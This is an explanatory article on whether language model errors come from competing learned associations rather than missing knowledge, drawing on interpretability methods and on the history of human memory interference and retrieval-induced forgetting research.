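# Interference from competing associations as a cause of language model errors

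## What it means for an error to come from interference

A language model continues a text one piece at a time, scoring every possible next piece and choosing among those with high scores. An error comes from interference when the model has learned the right answer, but the question also brings up something else it learned, and that other association scores higher. This differs from the usual explanation for a wrong answer, which is that the model never learned the right one. Psychologists developed the idea of interference to explain human forgetting, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

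*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a question that spread on social media in February 2026 as a test case. A user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Most models at the time recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Perhaps they had no working grasp of the fact that the car has to be at the car wash. Or perhaps they had it, but it was outweighed by the short distance, which is associated with walking in many texts. Both explanations predict the same answer, but they call for different repairs. A missing fact needs more or better training, while an outweighed one might need only a change to the prompt or to some part of the network.

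Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue that models have the relevant knowledge when they make these errors. They assembled 1,145 requests that each hide an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. From four models, they took the cases in which the model had remarked on the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked about the same facts again without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly in over 90% of those cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that remarks on the problem has already shown that it knows the relevant fact. Ignorance remains a possible explanation only where the model never raised the problem, which happened in 29% to 60% of all items, depending on the model.

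### Ignorance, weak access and interference

The *target* is the correct answer to the question, here "drive". A *competitor* is a wrong answer supported by an association the model learned in training or by something earlier in the prompt. "Walk" is a competitor because "50 metres" supports it.

In an *ignorance error*, the model does not hold the target in any usable form. In an *interference error*, the model holds the target, but a competitor outweighs it. In *weak access*, the model holds the target and no strong competitor stands in the way, but the question does not elicit it. Weak access is distinct from interference because weakening a competitor can help only when there is one.

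Weak access and interference can produce similar errors. In an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a model can say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club), yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Wrong answers scattered over many bands would suggest weak access, while naming the same better-known band every time would make interference plausible.

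Showing that a model holds a fact requires a test separate from the question it got wrong. Calderon and colleagues give the model the Wikipedia passage that states the fact, cut off just before the answer, and have it complete the sentence. A second version keeps the passage but ends with a direct question. The model *encodes* the fact if more than half of its gradable responses are right in either version. A *recall failure* is a failure to produce an encoded fact, whatever the reason.

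The test can err in both directions. A long passage may let the model work out a fact it never stored, so Calderon and colleagues turn off step-by-step reasoning here and leave out facts that are easy to guess. The model may also fail to recall a stored fact in either version. "Ignorance" is therefore always defined relative to a stated test. We also can't tell from a pass why the model failed on the original question, because weak access and interference both count as recall failures.

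### How a transformer scores the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, turns each one into a long list of numbers (a vector), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

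Attention heads and feed-forward neurons, both called *components*, make most of the additions to the running sum. An attention head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A feed-forward neuron responds to a pattern in the running sum by adding a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response and sometimes flipped in sign. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examined seven models, including CodeLlama-7b, which has 1,024 attention heads and 131,072 neurons.

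After the last layer, the network multiplies the running sum by a matrix with one column per token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called its *logit*. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Each token's logit is therefore a sum of contributions from the components, as Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) set out in *Formulation* (leaving aside a rescaling step that complicates the algebra). Measuring one component's contribution is called direct logit attribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this technique to find which components write the correct answer into the running sum.

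This additive structure gives "competition" a literal meaning. One head may add 3 points to "drive" while a group of neurons adds 5 to "walk", and the output depends on the totals. Rai and colleagues found something like this in a simple task, closing the right number of parentheses in a line of code. Their models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the right token always competes with three wrong ones. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b ranked the right token above the other three on almost every prompt, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy. So on most of the prompts the model got wrong, this head favoured the right token but the total favoured a wrong one.

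The last step, *softmax*, turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so one extra point multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7. The *margin* is the target's logit minus that of the strongest competitor, and its sign determines which of the two is more probable. Li and colleagues measured essentially this quantity for the car wash by comparing the log-probabilities of "walk" and "drive". For single tokens, the difference in log-probabilities equals the difference in logits. "Walk" was ahead in six of seven open-weight models, by 2.2 to 13.8 points on average depending on the model. A negative margin means that the competitor is ahead, but it can't distinguish a strong target that lost to a stronger competitor from a target that had little support to begin with.

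### A toy case

Suppose a question has 1,000 background answers, each with a score of 0, plus a target at 6 and a competitor at 8. The weights are e⁶ ≈ 403 for the target, e⁸ ≈ 2,981 for the competitor and 1 for each background answer. The target's probability is 403 / (403 + 2,981 + 1,000), or about 9%, against 68% for the competitor. Excluding the competitor raises the target's probability to 403 / 1,403, or about 29%. The target then ranks first, since each background answer gets less than 0.1%.

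The table compares this case with cases of ignorance and weak access. It also shows the effect of a *cue*, which is extra information given with the question that points towards the target. Here the cue adds 5 points to the target and nothing to anything else. Any competitor is still present in the cue column.

| Case | Target's score | Competitor's score | Target's probability as asked | Competitor excluded | Cue added |
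| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interference | 6 | 8 | 9% | 29% | 94% |
| Ignorance, competitor present | 0 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Weak access | 2 | none | 0.7% | n/a | 52% |
| Ignorance, no competitor | 0 | none | 0.1% | n/a | 13% |

Excluding the competitor also raises the target's probability when the error comes from ignorance, and by a larger factor (about four, compared with about three when it comes from interference). This happens because softmax divides the competitor's share among the remaining answers in proportion to their probabilities. So a rise in the target's probability is not evidence of interference, but the target ranking first among the remaining answers is.

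The car wash question is poorly suited to this test because it has only two options, so excluding "walk" leaves "drive" as the only answer, whatever information the model contains. The test has to weaken the support for "walk" instead, for example by removing the distance from the question.

The target's score stays at 6 throughout the interference case, and the competitor reduces only the target's probability. *Inhibition*, the active lowering of an answer's strength, is a separate and stronger claim. Wu and colleagues describe commonsense knowledge as "suppressed" by misleading details, but their behavioural results fit equally well with the competitor simply outweighing the target. Inhibition is possible in a transformer, since components can subtract from a token's score as well as add to it, but showing it requires measurements inside the network.

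In the weak-access row, whether a model that always picks the top token gets the question right depends on how much the background scores vary. If all thousand were exactly 0, the target at 2 would rank first and the model would be right. Real scores do vary, and if these had a standard deviation of 1 around 0, the highest would typically be a little above 3, ahead of the target. The cue raises the target to 7, well above the background scores.

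But the same cue raises a target from 0 to 5, which is also above the background's maximum of a little over 3. The model would then correctly answer a question whose answer it never stored, so recovering an answer with a cue does not by itself prove that the model had stored it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, in an experiment that started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could still guess Paris if told that the name begins with "P".

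To test whether the cue worked only as a hint, the researchers paired questions that had the same type of answer and whose correct first tokens the model rated about equally likely. They then gave each question both its own first token and its partner's. If the cue were only a hint, the model should continue "P" (Paris) and "L" (London) with the same confidence. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This real but fairly modest difference suggests that some of the recovered answers were already in the network, though it can't show whether that was true for any single question.

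### Looking inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internals can use *ablation*, which means switching off a component to see what changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes doing this by replacing the component's output with zero or an average value. If ablating a head that favours "walk" made the model answer "drive", that would be evidence for interference. It would not be conclusive, because later components depend on the outputs of earlier ones, so removing one head changes more than that head's own term in the sum.

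*Activation patching* copies internal values from one run of the model into another. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an illustration in which a model outputs "Rome" on a corrupted prompt, and copying in a value from a clean run changes the output to "Paris". The component that supplied the value therefore has a causal role in the answer. But patching has the same weakness as cueing, because if the clean prompt contained the answer, the copied value may simply carry it across.

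A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read information, such as the correct answer, from a model's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information in its later computation. A probe alone is therefore weak evidence that the model holds a target in usable form.

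### Two other senses of "interference"

Machine-learning researchers also speak of interference when new training damages old knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and that, once learned, these facts may increase errors on older ones. In the pure case, the change in weights overwrites the old fact. The target's score drops from 6 to 0, and the result is an ignorance error, which weakening a competitor will not repair. Fine-tuning could also leave the old fact intact and build a strong competitor beside it, which would produce interference errors. A drop in accuracy after training does not show which of the two occurred.

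"Interference" can also refer to unrelated features sharing the same dimensions of a network. A model's vectors usually have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so, as Loftus and colleagues point out, the token vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, just as three arrows drawn on a flat sheet cannot all be perpendicular. A component that raises one token's score will also slightly change the scores of some others. This kind of crosstalk can cause an error even when the model has learned no association between the question and the wrong answer.

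It is not always clear whether an error comes from interference. Rai and colleagues describe a neuron in CodeLlama-7b that adds a fixed vector favouring both the three-parenthesis and four-parenthesis tokens, so it cannot promote one without promoting the other. The wrong token gains partly because of this limitation, but it is still a competitor by the definition above, since something the model learned supports it on that kind of prompt.

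### What would establish interference

To show that an error came from interference, one needs evidence that the model has stored the correct answer, that an identifiable association competes with it, and that weakening only that association restores the correct answer.

A common way to show that a model has stored a fact is to ask an *isolated-fact question*, which asks for one needed fact with no competitor present. Hu and colleagues, who trace interference errors to associations that are frequent in training data, give the model a description of a physicist who never received the Nobel Prize and have it choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. They also ask separately whether each man received the prize. A model that gets both facts right and still picks Einstein looks like a case of interference. However, correct answers to two yes-or-no questions are weak evidence of storage,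 because a model that guessed at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

The experimenter has to name the competitor, and say what supports it, before looking at the error. Otherwise any wrong answer could count as a competitor, and no error could disprove the hypothesis. "Walk" easily meets this requirement, but a stray wrong date in a history question might not.

The word "alone" is the hardest part to test, because it requires a *matched control*, a version of the prompt that removes the competitor and keeps everything else as equal as possible. Raising the target's score isn't a substitute, since adding 9 points would lift even a target the model hasn't stored above a competitor at 8. Deleting the distance from the car-wash question isn't enough either, because that also makes the prompt shorter and vaguer. Even with a matched control, a right answer can mislead. Li and colleagues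 observe that a model may say "drive" merely because it treats driving as the safe choice, and such a model will still say "drive" when the user is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

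## How memory research separated competition from lost memories

When someone can't recall a word they learned yesterday, the word may be gone from memory, or it may still be there but inaccessible. Early psychologists mostly assumed that it was gone, because they believed that memories fade when people don't use them. *Interference theory*, MacLeod's history of the field, recounts how the American psychologist John McGeoch attacked that view in 1932. McGeoch argued that the passing of time by itself explains nothing, and he proposed two other causes of forgetting.

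McGeoch gave two causes of forgetting. One was interference through response competition, in which two answers attached to the same prompt compete and the person tends to give the stronger one. The other was a change of circumstances, which can weaken access to an answer by leaving the person without "the proper eliciting stimulus", even when nothing competes. As Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988) point out in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, McGeoch also assumed that learning a second answer does not change the strength of the first. Psychologists argued about that assumption for much of the next thirty years.

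The standard experiment used two lists of word pairs, with the same first words in both lists. A learner might study "lamp–river" and later "lamp–stone". If the second list makes the first harder to recall, the effect is called *retroactive interference*. If the first list makes the second harder to recall, it is called *proactive interference*.

Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin argued in 1940 that competition could not account for all the forgetting. Their subjects learned one list, practised a second for a varying number of trials, and then relearned the first. More practice on the second list made the first harder to recall. *Interference and Forgetting*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that people gave fewer second-list words by mistake after heavy practice, whereas competition alone should have made these intrusions more common. Melton and Irwin proposed a second process, *unlearning*,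 in which first-list answers keep coming to mind while people study the second list, turn out to be wrong, and lose strength.

Intrusions are a poor measure of competition, though, because they include only the wrong answers that people say aloud. "Stone" can interfere with recalling "river" even if the learner recognises it as wrong and doesn't say it. Thune and Underwood ran a similar experiment in 1943, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 trials on the second list. With more trials, people forgot more of the first list, while intrusions rose and then fell. Mensink and Raaijmakers reproduced both trends with a mathematical model that contains no unlearning. Its simulated learners correctly identify a word from the second list as such 46% of the time after 2 trials and 87% after 20, and they withhold the words they identify. The match doesn't strongly confirm the model, because other settings produce intrusions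 that only fall, but it does show that intrusions can become rarer without unlearning.

The other half of Melton and Irwin's result may need qualifying too. *Revisiting an old issue* varied how well people learned the second list without varying how often they retrieved it, and found the same amount of retroactive interference however well people had learned it. The extra forgetting in the older studies may therefore have come from retrieving the second list rather than from knowing it better, perhaps because retrieval actively suppressed competing associations from the first list.

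### Letting people give both answers

Barnes and Underwood (1959) tried to remove competition by asking subjects for both words they had learned to pair with the same first word. Subjects learned a list of eight pairs until they got through it once without a mistake, and then had 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials on a second list with the same first words. When shown "lamp", they could write down both "river" from the first list and "stone" from the second. Recall of the first list fell from roughly 80% after one trial on the second list to about half after 20, while recall of the second list rose.

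The two answers didn't have to compete, so many psychologists took the decline as proof of unlearning. Barnes and Underwood were more careful. MacLeod notes that they compared it to extinction in animal learning, where an animal gradually stops making a response that no longer earns a reward. The tendency to respond weakens, but the animal doesn't forget the response.

In the 1960s, Koppenaal and others also found proactive interference on tests that let people give both answers. Unlearning can't explain this, because people learned the second list last, so no later list could have weakened it. Either competition persists on these tests, or some third process causes the interference.

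Mensink and Raaijmakers' model shows how competition could survive. It treats recall as a search. On each attempt, the prompt and the current context bring up one stored pair, and the chance of getting the target is its share of the total strength:

P(target) = target's strength / (target's strength + competitor's strength + strength of everything else)

A pair's strength is the product of its link to the prompt and its link to the context. The learner stops searching after four failed attempts, but after finding one answer, the learner gets four more attempts to find the other.

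Suppose a learner has just written "stone" and is now searching for "river". If the two pairs are equally strong and nothing else matters, each attempt finds "river" half the time, and the chance of finding it within four attempts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. If practice has made "stone" nine times as strong, each attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, and the chance over four attempts drops to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The strength of "river" is the same in both cases. (The full model adds a step in which the learner reconstructs the word from the stored pair, which can also fail.)

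This reproduces the pattern that Barnes and Underwood found. Unlearning may still happen, but their experiment no longer proves it. When people are asked for both answers, they don't have to choose between two words they already have in mind, but the words can still compete while people search their memory.

Spontaneous recovery is another test for lasting loss, since a memory that returns without further study can't have been erased. In a 1948 experiment that MacLeod describes, Underwood found that people recalled the second list better than the first after five hours, but recalled the two equally well after two days, because recall of the second list had declined while recall of the first held steady. *Interference and Forgetting* calls the later support for unlearning and recovery unambiguous, but Mensink and Raaijmakers consider the evidence for recovery shaky, partly because Koppenaal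 found no recovery when people could give both answers. Their caution seems right, since steady recall is much weaker evidence of recovery than improved recall.

### Dividing a cue's support

If stored items share the support that a prompt provides, each item should get less as more are added. Watkins and Watkins called this the *cue-overload principle* in 1975. A cue such as "the last list" becomes less effective as it covers more words, which would explain why people recall a smaller fraction of a longer list. Gardiner (1983), in *Tests of the generality of the cue-overload principle*, notes that the principle gives no mechanism and no exact relationship between the number of items and recall. In her experiments, it did not hold when the words differed in how typical they were of their category. Recall apparently depends on the strengths of a cue's associates as well as their number.

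The *fan effect*, which John Anderson reported in 1974, shows the same kind of division in response times. People memorised sentences such as "The hippie is in the park", in which each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. They then judged whether test sentences were among those they had learned. They took about 1.11 seconds to accept a studied sentence when its person and place each appeared in only that sentence, and about 1.36 seconds when each appeared in three.

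In the later version of Anderson's theory, a fact receives activation from each concept in the question, and a concept with n associated facts gives each of them less, by an amount proportional to ln n. Response time is a fixed part plus a part that grows exponentially as activation falls. Anderson and Reder (1999) gave the person and the place a weight of one third each. Increasing the facts per concept from one to three therefore lowers activation by 2/3 × ln 3, or about 0.73, and multiplies the variable part of the response time by e^0.73, or about 2.1. Subtracting their fixed part of about 0.85 seconds from the observed times leaves a variable part that roughly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.51 seconds.

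People had memorised the sentences before the test, so they are unlikely to have been slow because they didn't know them. But the main result is a delay, and applying it to wrong answers requires a further assumption. The number of associates also doesn't by itself determine whether people slow down. Radvansky and Zacks (1991) found that people slowed down when they had learned that one object was in several places, but not when several objects were in one place. They suggested that people combine the objects in one place into a single mental picture, which leaves fewer separate memories to compete.

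### Cues that recover missing words

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, drew the distinction that most later work relies on. A memory is *available* if it is in storage and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They read lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to 929 high-school students, naming the category before each word or group of words ("weapons: bomb, cannon"). Half of the students then wrote down the words they remembered without seeing the category names, and the other half did so with the names in front of them. Both halves had heard the same lists under the same conditions, so any difference in how many words they remembered had to arise at recall.

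The difference was largest for 48 words from 48 categories. Students given the category names recalled about 35 words, and those without them recalled about 16. The names made no significant difference for 12 words in three categories, presumably because students could remember the categories unaided.

Some of the gain could have come from guessing, since a student who sees "four-footed animals" might write "cow" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list with the smallest significant difference. Students given category names wrote an average of 3.1 more words than those without them. Based on norms for how often people think of each word when given its category, guessing would add only 0.16 correct words, but the students actually gained 1.7.

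When students recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled an average of 2.32 words from it, with or without the category names. So the names helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed, but did little to help them recall more words within a category. This is good evidence that the missing words were in memory, but poor evidence that interference had blocked them, because weak access would produce the same result and the experiment identified no particular competitor.

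Tulving and Psotka (1971) introduced competing material by having people learn between one and six lists, each with 24 words in six categories. In free recall, people remembered less of a list the more lists had followed it. Giving people the category names removed most of this retroactive interference, which shows that most of the words were still in memory. The later lists plausibly caused the forgetting, though the time they took may also have contributed. Bäuml (1996) reports that modern theories explain retroactive interference mainly as retrieval failure, whereas earlier theories emphasised loss from storage.

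Delos Wickens and colleagues found a similar recovery over much shorter periods. In their task, a person studies three items, counts backwards to prevent rehearsal, and then tries to recall them. Recall gets worse over successive trials with the same kind of material, but largely recovers when the material changes. Wickens called this recovery *release from proactive interference*. In the standard version, one group gets three trials with fruits and then one with, say, animals, while a control group gets a fourth set of fruits.

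At first researchers assumed that people stored the new kind of word better. John Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972) tested this with a change that people didn't notice, from outdoor games to indoor games. Recall improved if the experimenters pointed out the change beforehand, but also if they mentioned it only after people had heard the words, when it was too late to affect how they took them in. In *Components of Short-Term Proactive Interference*, Loftus and Patterson (1975) ran a series of such trials and then asked people to recall all the words they had seen. People recalled words from later trials at least as well as words from the first. This also suggests that recall dropped during the trials because the words were hard to retrieve.

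Cues can sometimes make recall worse. In experiments by Norman Slamecka in the late 1960s, people who saw some of the words from a list again before recall remembered fewer of the remaining words. Gardiner's thesis describes Henry Roediger's explanation that a cue helps when it reminds the person of a category they would have missed, and hurts when it gives more than that, because the extra words act like additions to the list and compete with the rest. The words people recall first can have the same effect on later ones. In *Inhibiting effects of recall*, Roediger considers this at least part of the reason why people can't retrieve everything they have stored.

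### Taking away the misleading option

The question came up again in eyewitness research in the 1970s. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car accident and then asked some of them a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. Those people were more likely to choose the wrong sign on a later test. One interpretation was that the false detail had overwritten the true one.

McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) pointed out that the standard test would give this result even if nobody's memory had changed. In one of their examples, people saw a theft in which a hammer appeared, and some of them later read that it was a wrench. The standard test offered "hammer" and "wrench". Suppose 50 people out of 100 noticed the hammer. Without the misleading text, the other 50 guess and 25 of them are right, so 75 people choose "hammer". With the text, suppose 30 of those who never noticed the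 hammer remember reading "wrench" and choose it. The remaining 20 guess and 10 of them are right, so the total falls to 60, even though everyone who noticed the hammer still remembers it.

Their modified test replaced "wrench" with a new wrong option, "screwdriver". People who never noticed the hammer now have to guess, whether or not they read the text, so each group should give 75 correct answers if the text destroyed no memories. If the text destroyed the memory in 20 of the 50 people who noticed the hammer, 30 readers would know the answer, 35 of the other 70 would guess correctly, and the readers' total would be 65.

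| Average over six experiments | Not misled | Misled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard test (misleading option offered) | 72% correct | 37% correct |
| Modified test (misleading option replaced) | 75% correct | 72% correct |

When the misleading option was removed from the test, the effect almost disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that the misleading information erased the memory of "hammer" or blocked access to it, since in either case people would have had to guess. Much of the original effect could therefore have come from people who had no memory of the true detail to begin with and accepted the false one. Such errors are easy to mistake for interference, but they would come from not knowing the true detail when a competing answer was present.

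A test with two options isn't very sensitive, because half the people who have lost the memory will still guess correctly. When Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) pooled later experiments with the modified test, they found a small but reliable deficit in the misled groups. Some memory impairment probably does occur, but far less than the standard test suggested.

### Savings in relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus had a way to detect memories that people can't recall at all, decades before the dispute about competition began. In the work he published in 1885, translated as *Memory*, he learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and learned them again. *Savings* are the share of the original effort that relearning no longer requires:

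savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time

If a list takes 1,000 seconds to learn and 660 seconds to relearn, the savings are 34%, about what Ebbinghaus found after one day. He found savings of 58% after 20 minutes and still 21% after a month.

These figures are for whole lists, and he may still have been able to recall parts of them. In the 1970s, Thomas Nelson ran a stricter test on individual pairs of numbers and words that people had learned weeks before. Even pairs they could no longer recall were easier to relearn than altered pairs. But if an altered pair combines an old number with a new word, proactive interference from the old word can slow the new learning, and that slowing alone would make the old pair seem to show savings.

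Savings can also come from partial memories that would never have been enough to produce the answer. A person who remembers only that a word was short and began with a vowel will relearn it faster. Savings therefore show that some memory remains, but not that the person holds the target in usable form.

### Damaged access and damaged storage

Neuropsychologists faced the problem in patients who seemed to have lost the meanings of words after brain damage. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice (1979) studied a man, A.R., who often couldn't read a word aloud but could say what category it belonged to. They argued that the meanings were intact and that A.R. had trouble reaching them from print. Researchers used this and later cases to develop criteria for telling lost meanings from meanings a patient can't reach.

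If the damage is to storage, a patient should fail on the same words every time, and cues and extra time should help little. Common words should survive better than rare ones, because people are thought to store them more robustly. If the damage is to access, the patient should fail on different words from session to session, cues should help, and how common a word is should matter less. Patients should also do better when the examiner leaves longer gaps between questions. Warrington and McCarthy described such a patient in 1983. The patient's word comprehension improved greatly with longer gaps, as if each answer left the system briefly unable to respond.

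A patient who fails on the same words in repeated sessions may still have those words in memory. Suppose a patient gets half of the words right in each of two sessions. If the other half are lost, the patient fails on 50% of the words both times. If every word has an independent 50% chance of success each time, the patient fails on 25% both times. But suppose all the words are still stored and some are harder to reach, so that half have a 90% chance of success in each session and half have a 10% chance. The patient then fails both times on 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² of the words, or 41%, which is close to the 50% expected if words were lost.

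Rapp and Caramazza (1993) objected more generally that the criteria follow only from a theory of how storage and access work, and nobody had stated one in enough detail. Recall of a partly degraded memory might succeed one day and fail the next, which looks like an access problem, while a permanently broken route to an intact memory would cause failure every time, as if the memory itself were damaged. They also pointed out that patients often meet some criteria for each kind of damage.

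Warrington and Cipolotti (1996) replied with evidence from six patients. Two were inconsistent, sensitive to the speed of testing and largely unaffected by frequency, while the other four showed the opposite pattern. Because the criteria went together in these patients, a real distinction is more plausible, though six patients is a small sample. Gotts and Plaut (2002) supplied some of the missing theory with a simulated neural network. Damage to the network's connections produced storage-like errors, while damage that left units slow to recover after activity produced access-like errors.

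Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2006) compared ten patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, with ten who had comprehension problems after a stroke. The dementia patients performed consistently across tasks and did better with common words. The stroke patients' performance varied with the demands of the task and improved with cues, which the researchers attributed to poor control over what knowledge to use. These results fit the broad distinction between lost knowledge and damaged access, but they also suggest that "damaged access" covers several problems, including slow recovery after a response and difficulty choosing among competing meanings.

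### What each test assumes

| Test | Assumption | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for both answers | Competition ends when people needn't choose | A strong competitor can still dominate the search, so an intact memory looks weakened |
| Giving a category cue | The cue only helps people reach what they stored | It can make guessing easier, or add competitors of its own |
| Changing the category | The new material differs only in how much competes with it | The new words may be easier, or attract more attention |
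| Replacing the misleading option | The replacement is no more tempting to one group than to the other | Guessing hides small losses |
| Relearning | The old and new items are equally hard to learn | Practice, partial memories or a slowed comparison item can look like stored knowledge |
| Repeating the test | Lost items fail every time, and items out of reach vary | Hard-to-reach items fail consistently, and degraded ones vary |

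A memory test can show that a memory survived but not that it is gone, because a better cue might still recover it. Even recognition tests miss stored words, though they seem to demand very little. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 word pairs until they had recalled them all perfectly twice. When tested on the second words alone, they then failed to recognise about 10% of them. Real loss is just as hard to rule out. Wixted (2004) notes that psychologists once almost universally rejected decay as a cause of forgetting but have since readmitted it as a possible contributor.

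## Whether people suppress competing memories

In McGeoch's account, people recall a competing answer instead of the correct one, but the correct one is not weakened. Since the 1990s, many psychologists have argued that people also inhibit wrong memories that come to mind, which makes those memories harder to recall later. This is still disputed because, as *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* notes in its review, other accounts explain the same findings through blocking, interference or a change of context.

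### How outweighing and inhibition differ

Suppose someone learns "orange" and "banana" in a list of fruits, practises recalling "orange", and later has trouble recalling "banana". One explanation is that practice only strengthened "orange", so the cue "fruit" now brings it to mind more often and "banana" less often. Another is inhibition, in which "banana" came to mind while the person was searching for "orange" and the person suppressed it.

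Strengthening a competing word and weakening the word itself can produce exactly the same forgetting. Under Mensink and Raaijmakers' rule, a word's chance of coming up on each attempt is its share of the total strength. If the strengths under "fruit" are 4 for "banana", 4 for "orange" and 2 for everything else, "banana" has a 40% chance. Raising "orange" to 14 cuts this to 4/20, or 20%. Lowering "banana" to 1.5 instead gives 1.5/7.5, which is also 20%.

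A cue that has nothing to do with "orange" separates them. Suppose "monkey" brings up "banana" with strength 4 against 6 for other things.

| | Chance of "banana" given "fruit" | Chance of "banana" given "monkey" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before practice | 40% | 40% |
| After practice, "orange" strengthened | 20% | 40% |
| After practice, "banana" inhibited | 20% | 20% |

This test works only if inhibition acts on the memory itself. *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval* (Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues, 2014) reports that some theorists think inhibition may weaken only the link between "fruit" and "banana". In that case, "monkey" would still cue "banana" as well as before, and the test could not distinguish inhibition from competition.

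The two explanations also differ on when "banana" becomes harder to recall. If competition is the cause, this happens at the final test, so anything that strengthens "orange" should hurt recall of "banana", including simply rereading "orange", and more strengthening should hurt more. If inhibition is the cause, it happens during practice, and only if "banana" gets in the way then, so how strong "orange" becomes shouldn't matter.

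### The retrieval-practice experiment

Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, had 36 students study 48 pairs such as "Fruit Orange", six from each of eight categories. The students then practised recalling half the members of half the categories, three times each, when shown the category and the word's first two letters ("Fruit Or"). After 20 minutes on an unrelated reasoning task, they took a surprise test in which they saw each category name and wrote down every member they remembered.

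| Class of word | Example, if the student practised "orange" and no trees | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practised | orange | 73.6% |
| Unpractised, from a practised category | banana | 37.5% |
| From a category with no practice | hickory | 48.4% |

The practised words scored about 25 points higher than the baseline words from untouched categories, but unpractised words from the practised categories, such as "banana", surprisingly scored about 11 points lower. The students had studied these words in the same way as the baseline words and practised neither, so the loss must come from practising other words in the same category. Psychologists call this loss *retrieval-induced forgetting*.

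Competition could produce this result, because students tended to write down the practised words first, and recalling some words can block others. So in a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues controlled the order of recall by giving the first two letters of each word at the final test, and the forgetting remained.

The first experiment also produced a result that a simple competition model doesn't predict. Half of the categories contained typical members and half contained unusual ones. If practice strengthens typical and unusual words by the same proportion, unpractised words should lose the same fraction of their recall in both kinds of category. But among unpractised words, recall of typical ones fell from 56.0% to 40.3%, a loss of 28%, while recall of unusual ones fell from 41.0% to 34.7%, a loss of 15%. Inhibition could explain the difference, because a typical fruit comes to mind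 when someone is searching for "orange" and has to be suppressed, while an obscure one doesn't interfere.

### The claimed signs of inhibition

Later experiments compared the two explanations more directly. Anderson and Spellman (1995) tested for forgetting under an independent cue. They had people study "blood" and "tomato" as red things, and "radish" and "cracker" as foods. Practising "red–blood" made "radish" harder to recall when the cue was "food". Nobody had practised anything under "food", so no strengthened food could block "radish". But because a radish is red, it might have come to mind during practice and been suppressed.

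Ciranni and Shimamura (1999) tested whether forgetting depends on retrieval by replacing retrieval practice with rereading. Rereading strengthened the practised items about as much as retrieval did but caused no forgetting of the others. In 2000, Anderson and colleagues reversed the task, showing people "orange" and asking them to complete "fr" to make the category name, "fruit". This should also strengthen the link between the two words, but without a search among fruits, and it caused no forgetting.

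In 2006, Benjamin Storm and colleagues tested whether forgetting depends on how strong the practised items become. They gave people cues that no answer fits, such as a fruit beginning with "wo". People could not strengthen an answer they never found, yet they still forgot other members of the category. If this is right, searching for an answer is enough to cause forgetting, even without a stronger competitor.

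### The case against inhibition

MacLeod, Dodd and colleagues (2003), in *In Opposition to Inhibition*, argue that psychologists reasoned in a circle when they called any drop in performance below a baseline "inhibition" and then took the drop as evidence of an inhibiting mechanism. MacLeod and colleagues accept that neurons inhibit one another, but deny that this is evidence about whether thoughts do. They propose calling the drop a "cost", which doesn't assume a cause.

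MacLeod and colleagues take their main evidence on retrieval-induced forgetting from Williams and Zacks (2001), who repeated the key experiments. Williams and Zacks found the basic forgetting again, but not the larger loss for typical words or the forgetting under an independent cue. MacLeod and colleagues suggest that practice instead disrupts the way people organised a category when they studied it. Someone who memorised the fruits in a particular order may struggle to recall that order after practising half of them. They concede that nobody had tested this idea directly.

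They make a similar argument about experiments in which people study a list and are then told to forget it. People later recall less of that list, and the usual explanation was that they inhibit it. In MacLeod's laboratory, people who were told only to stop rehearsing the first list recalled about as much of it as people told to forget it. A lack of rehearsal would explain both results.

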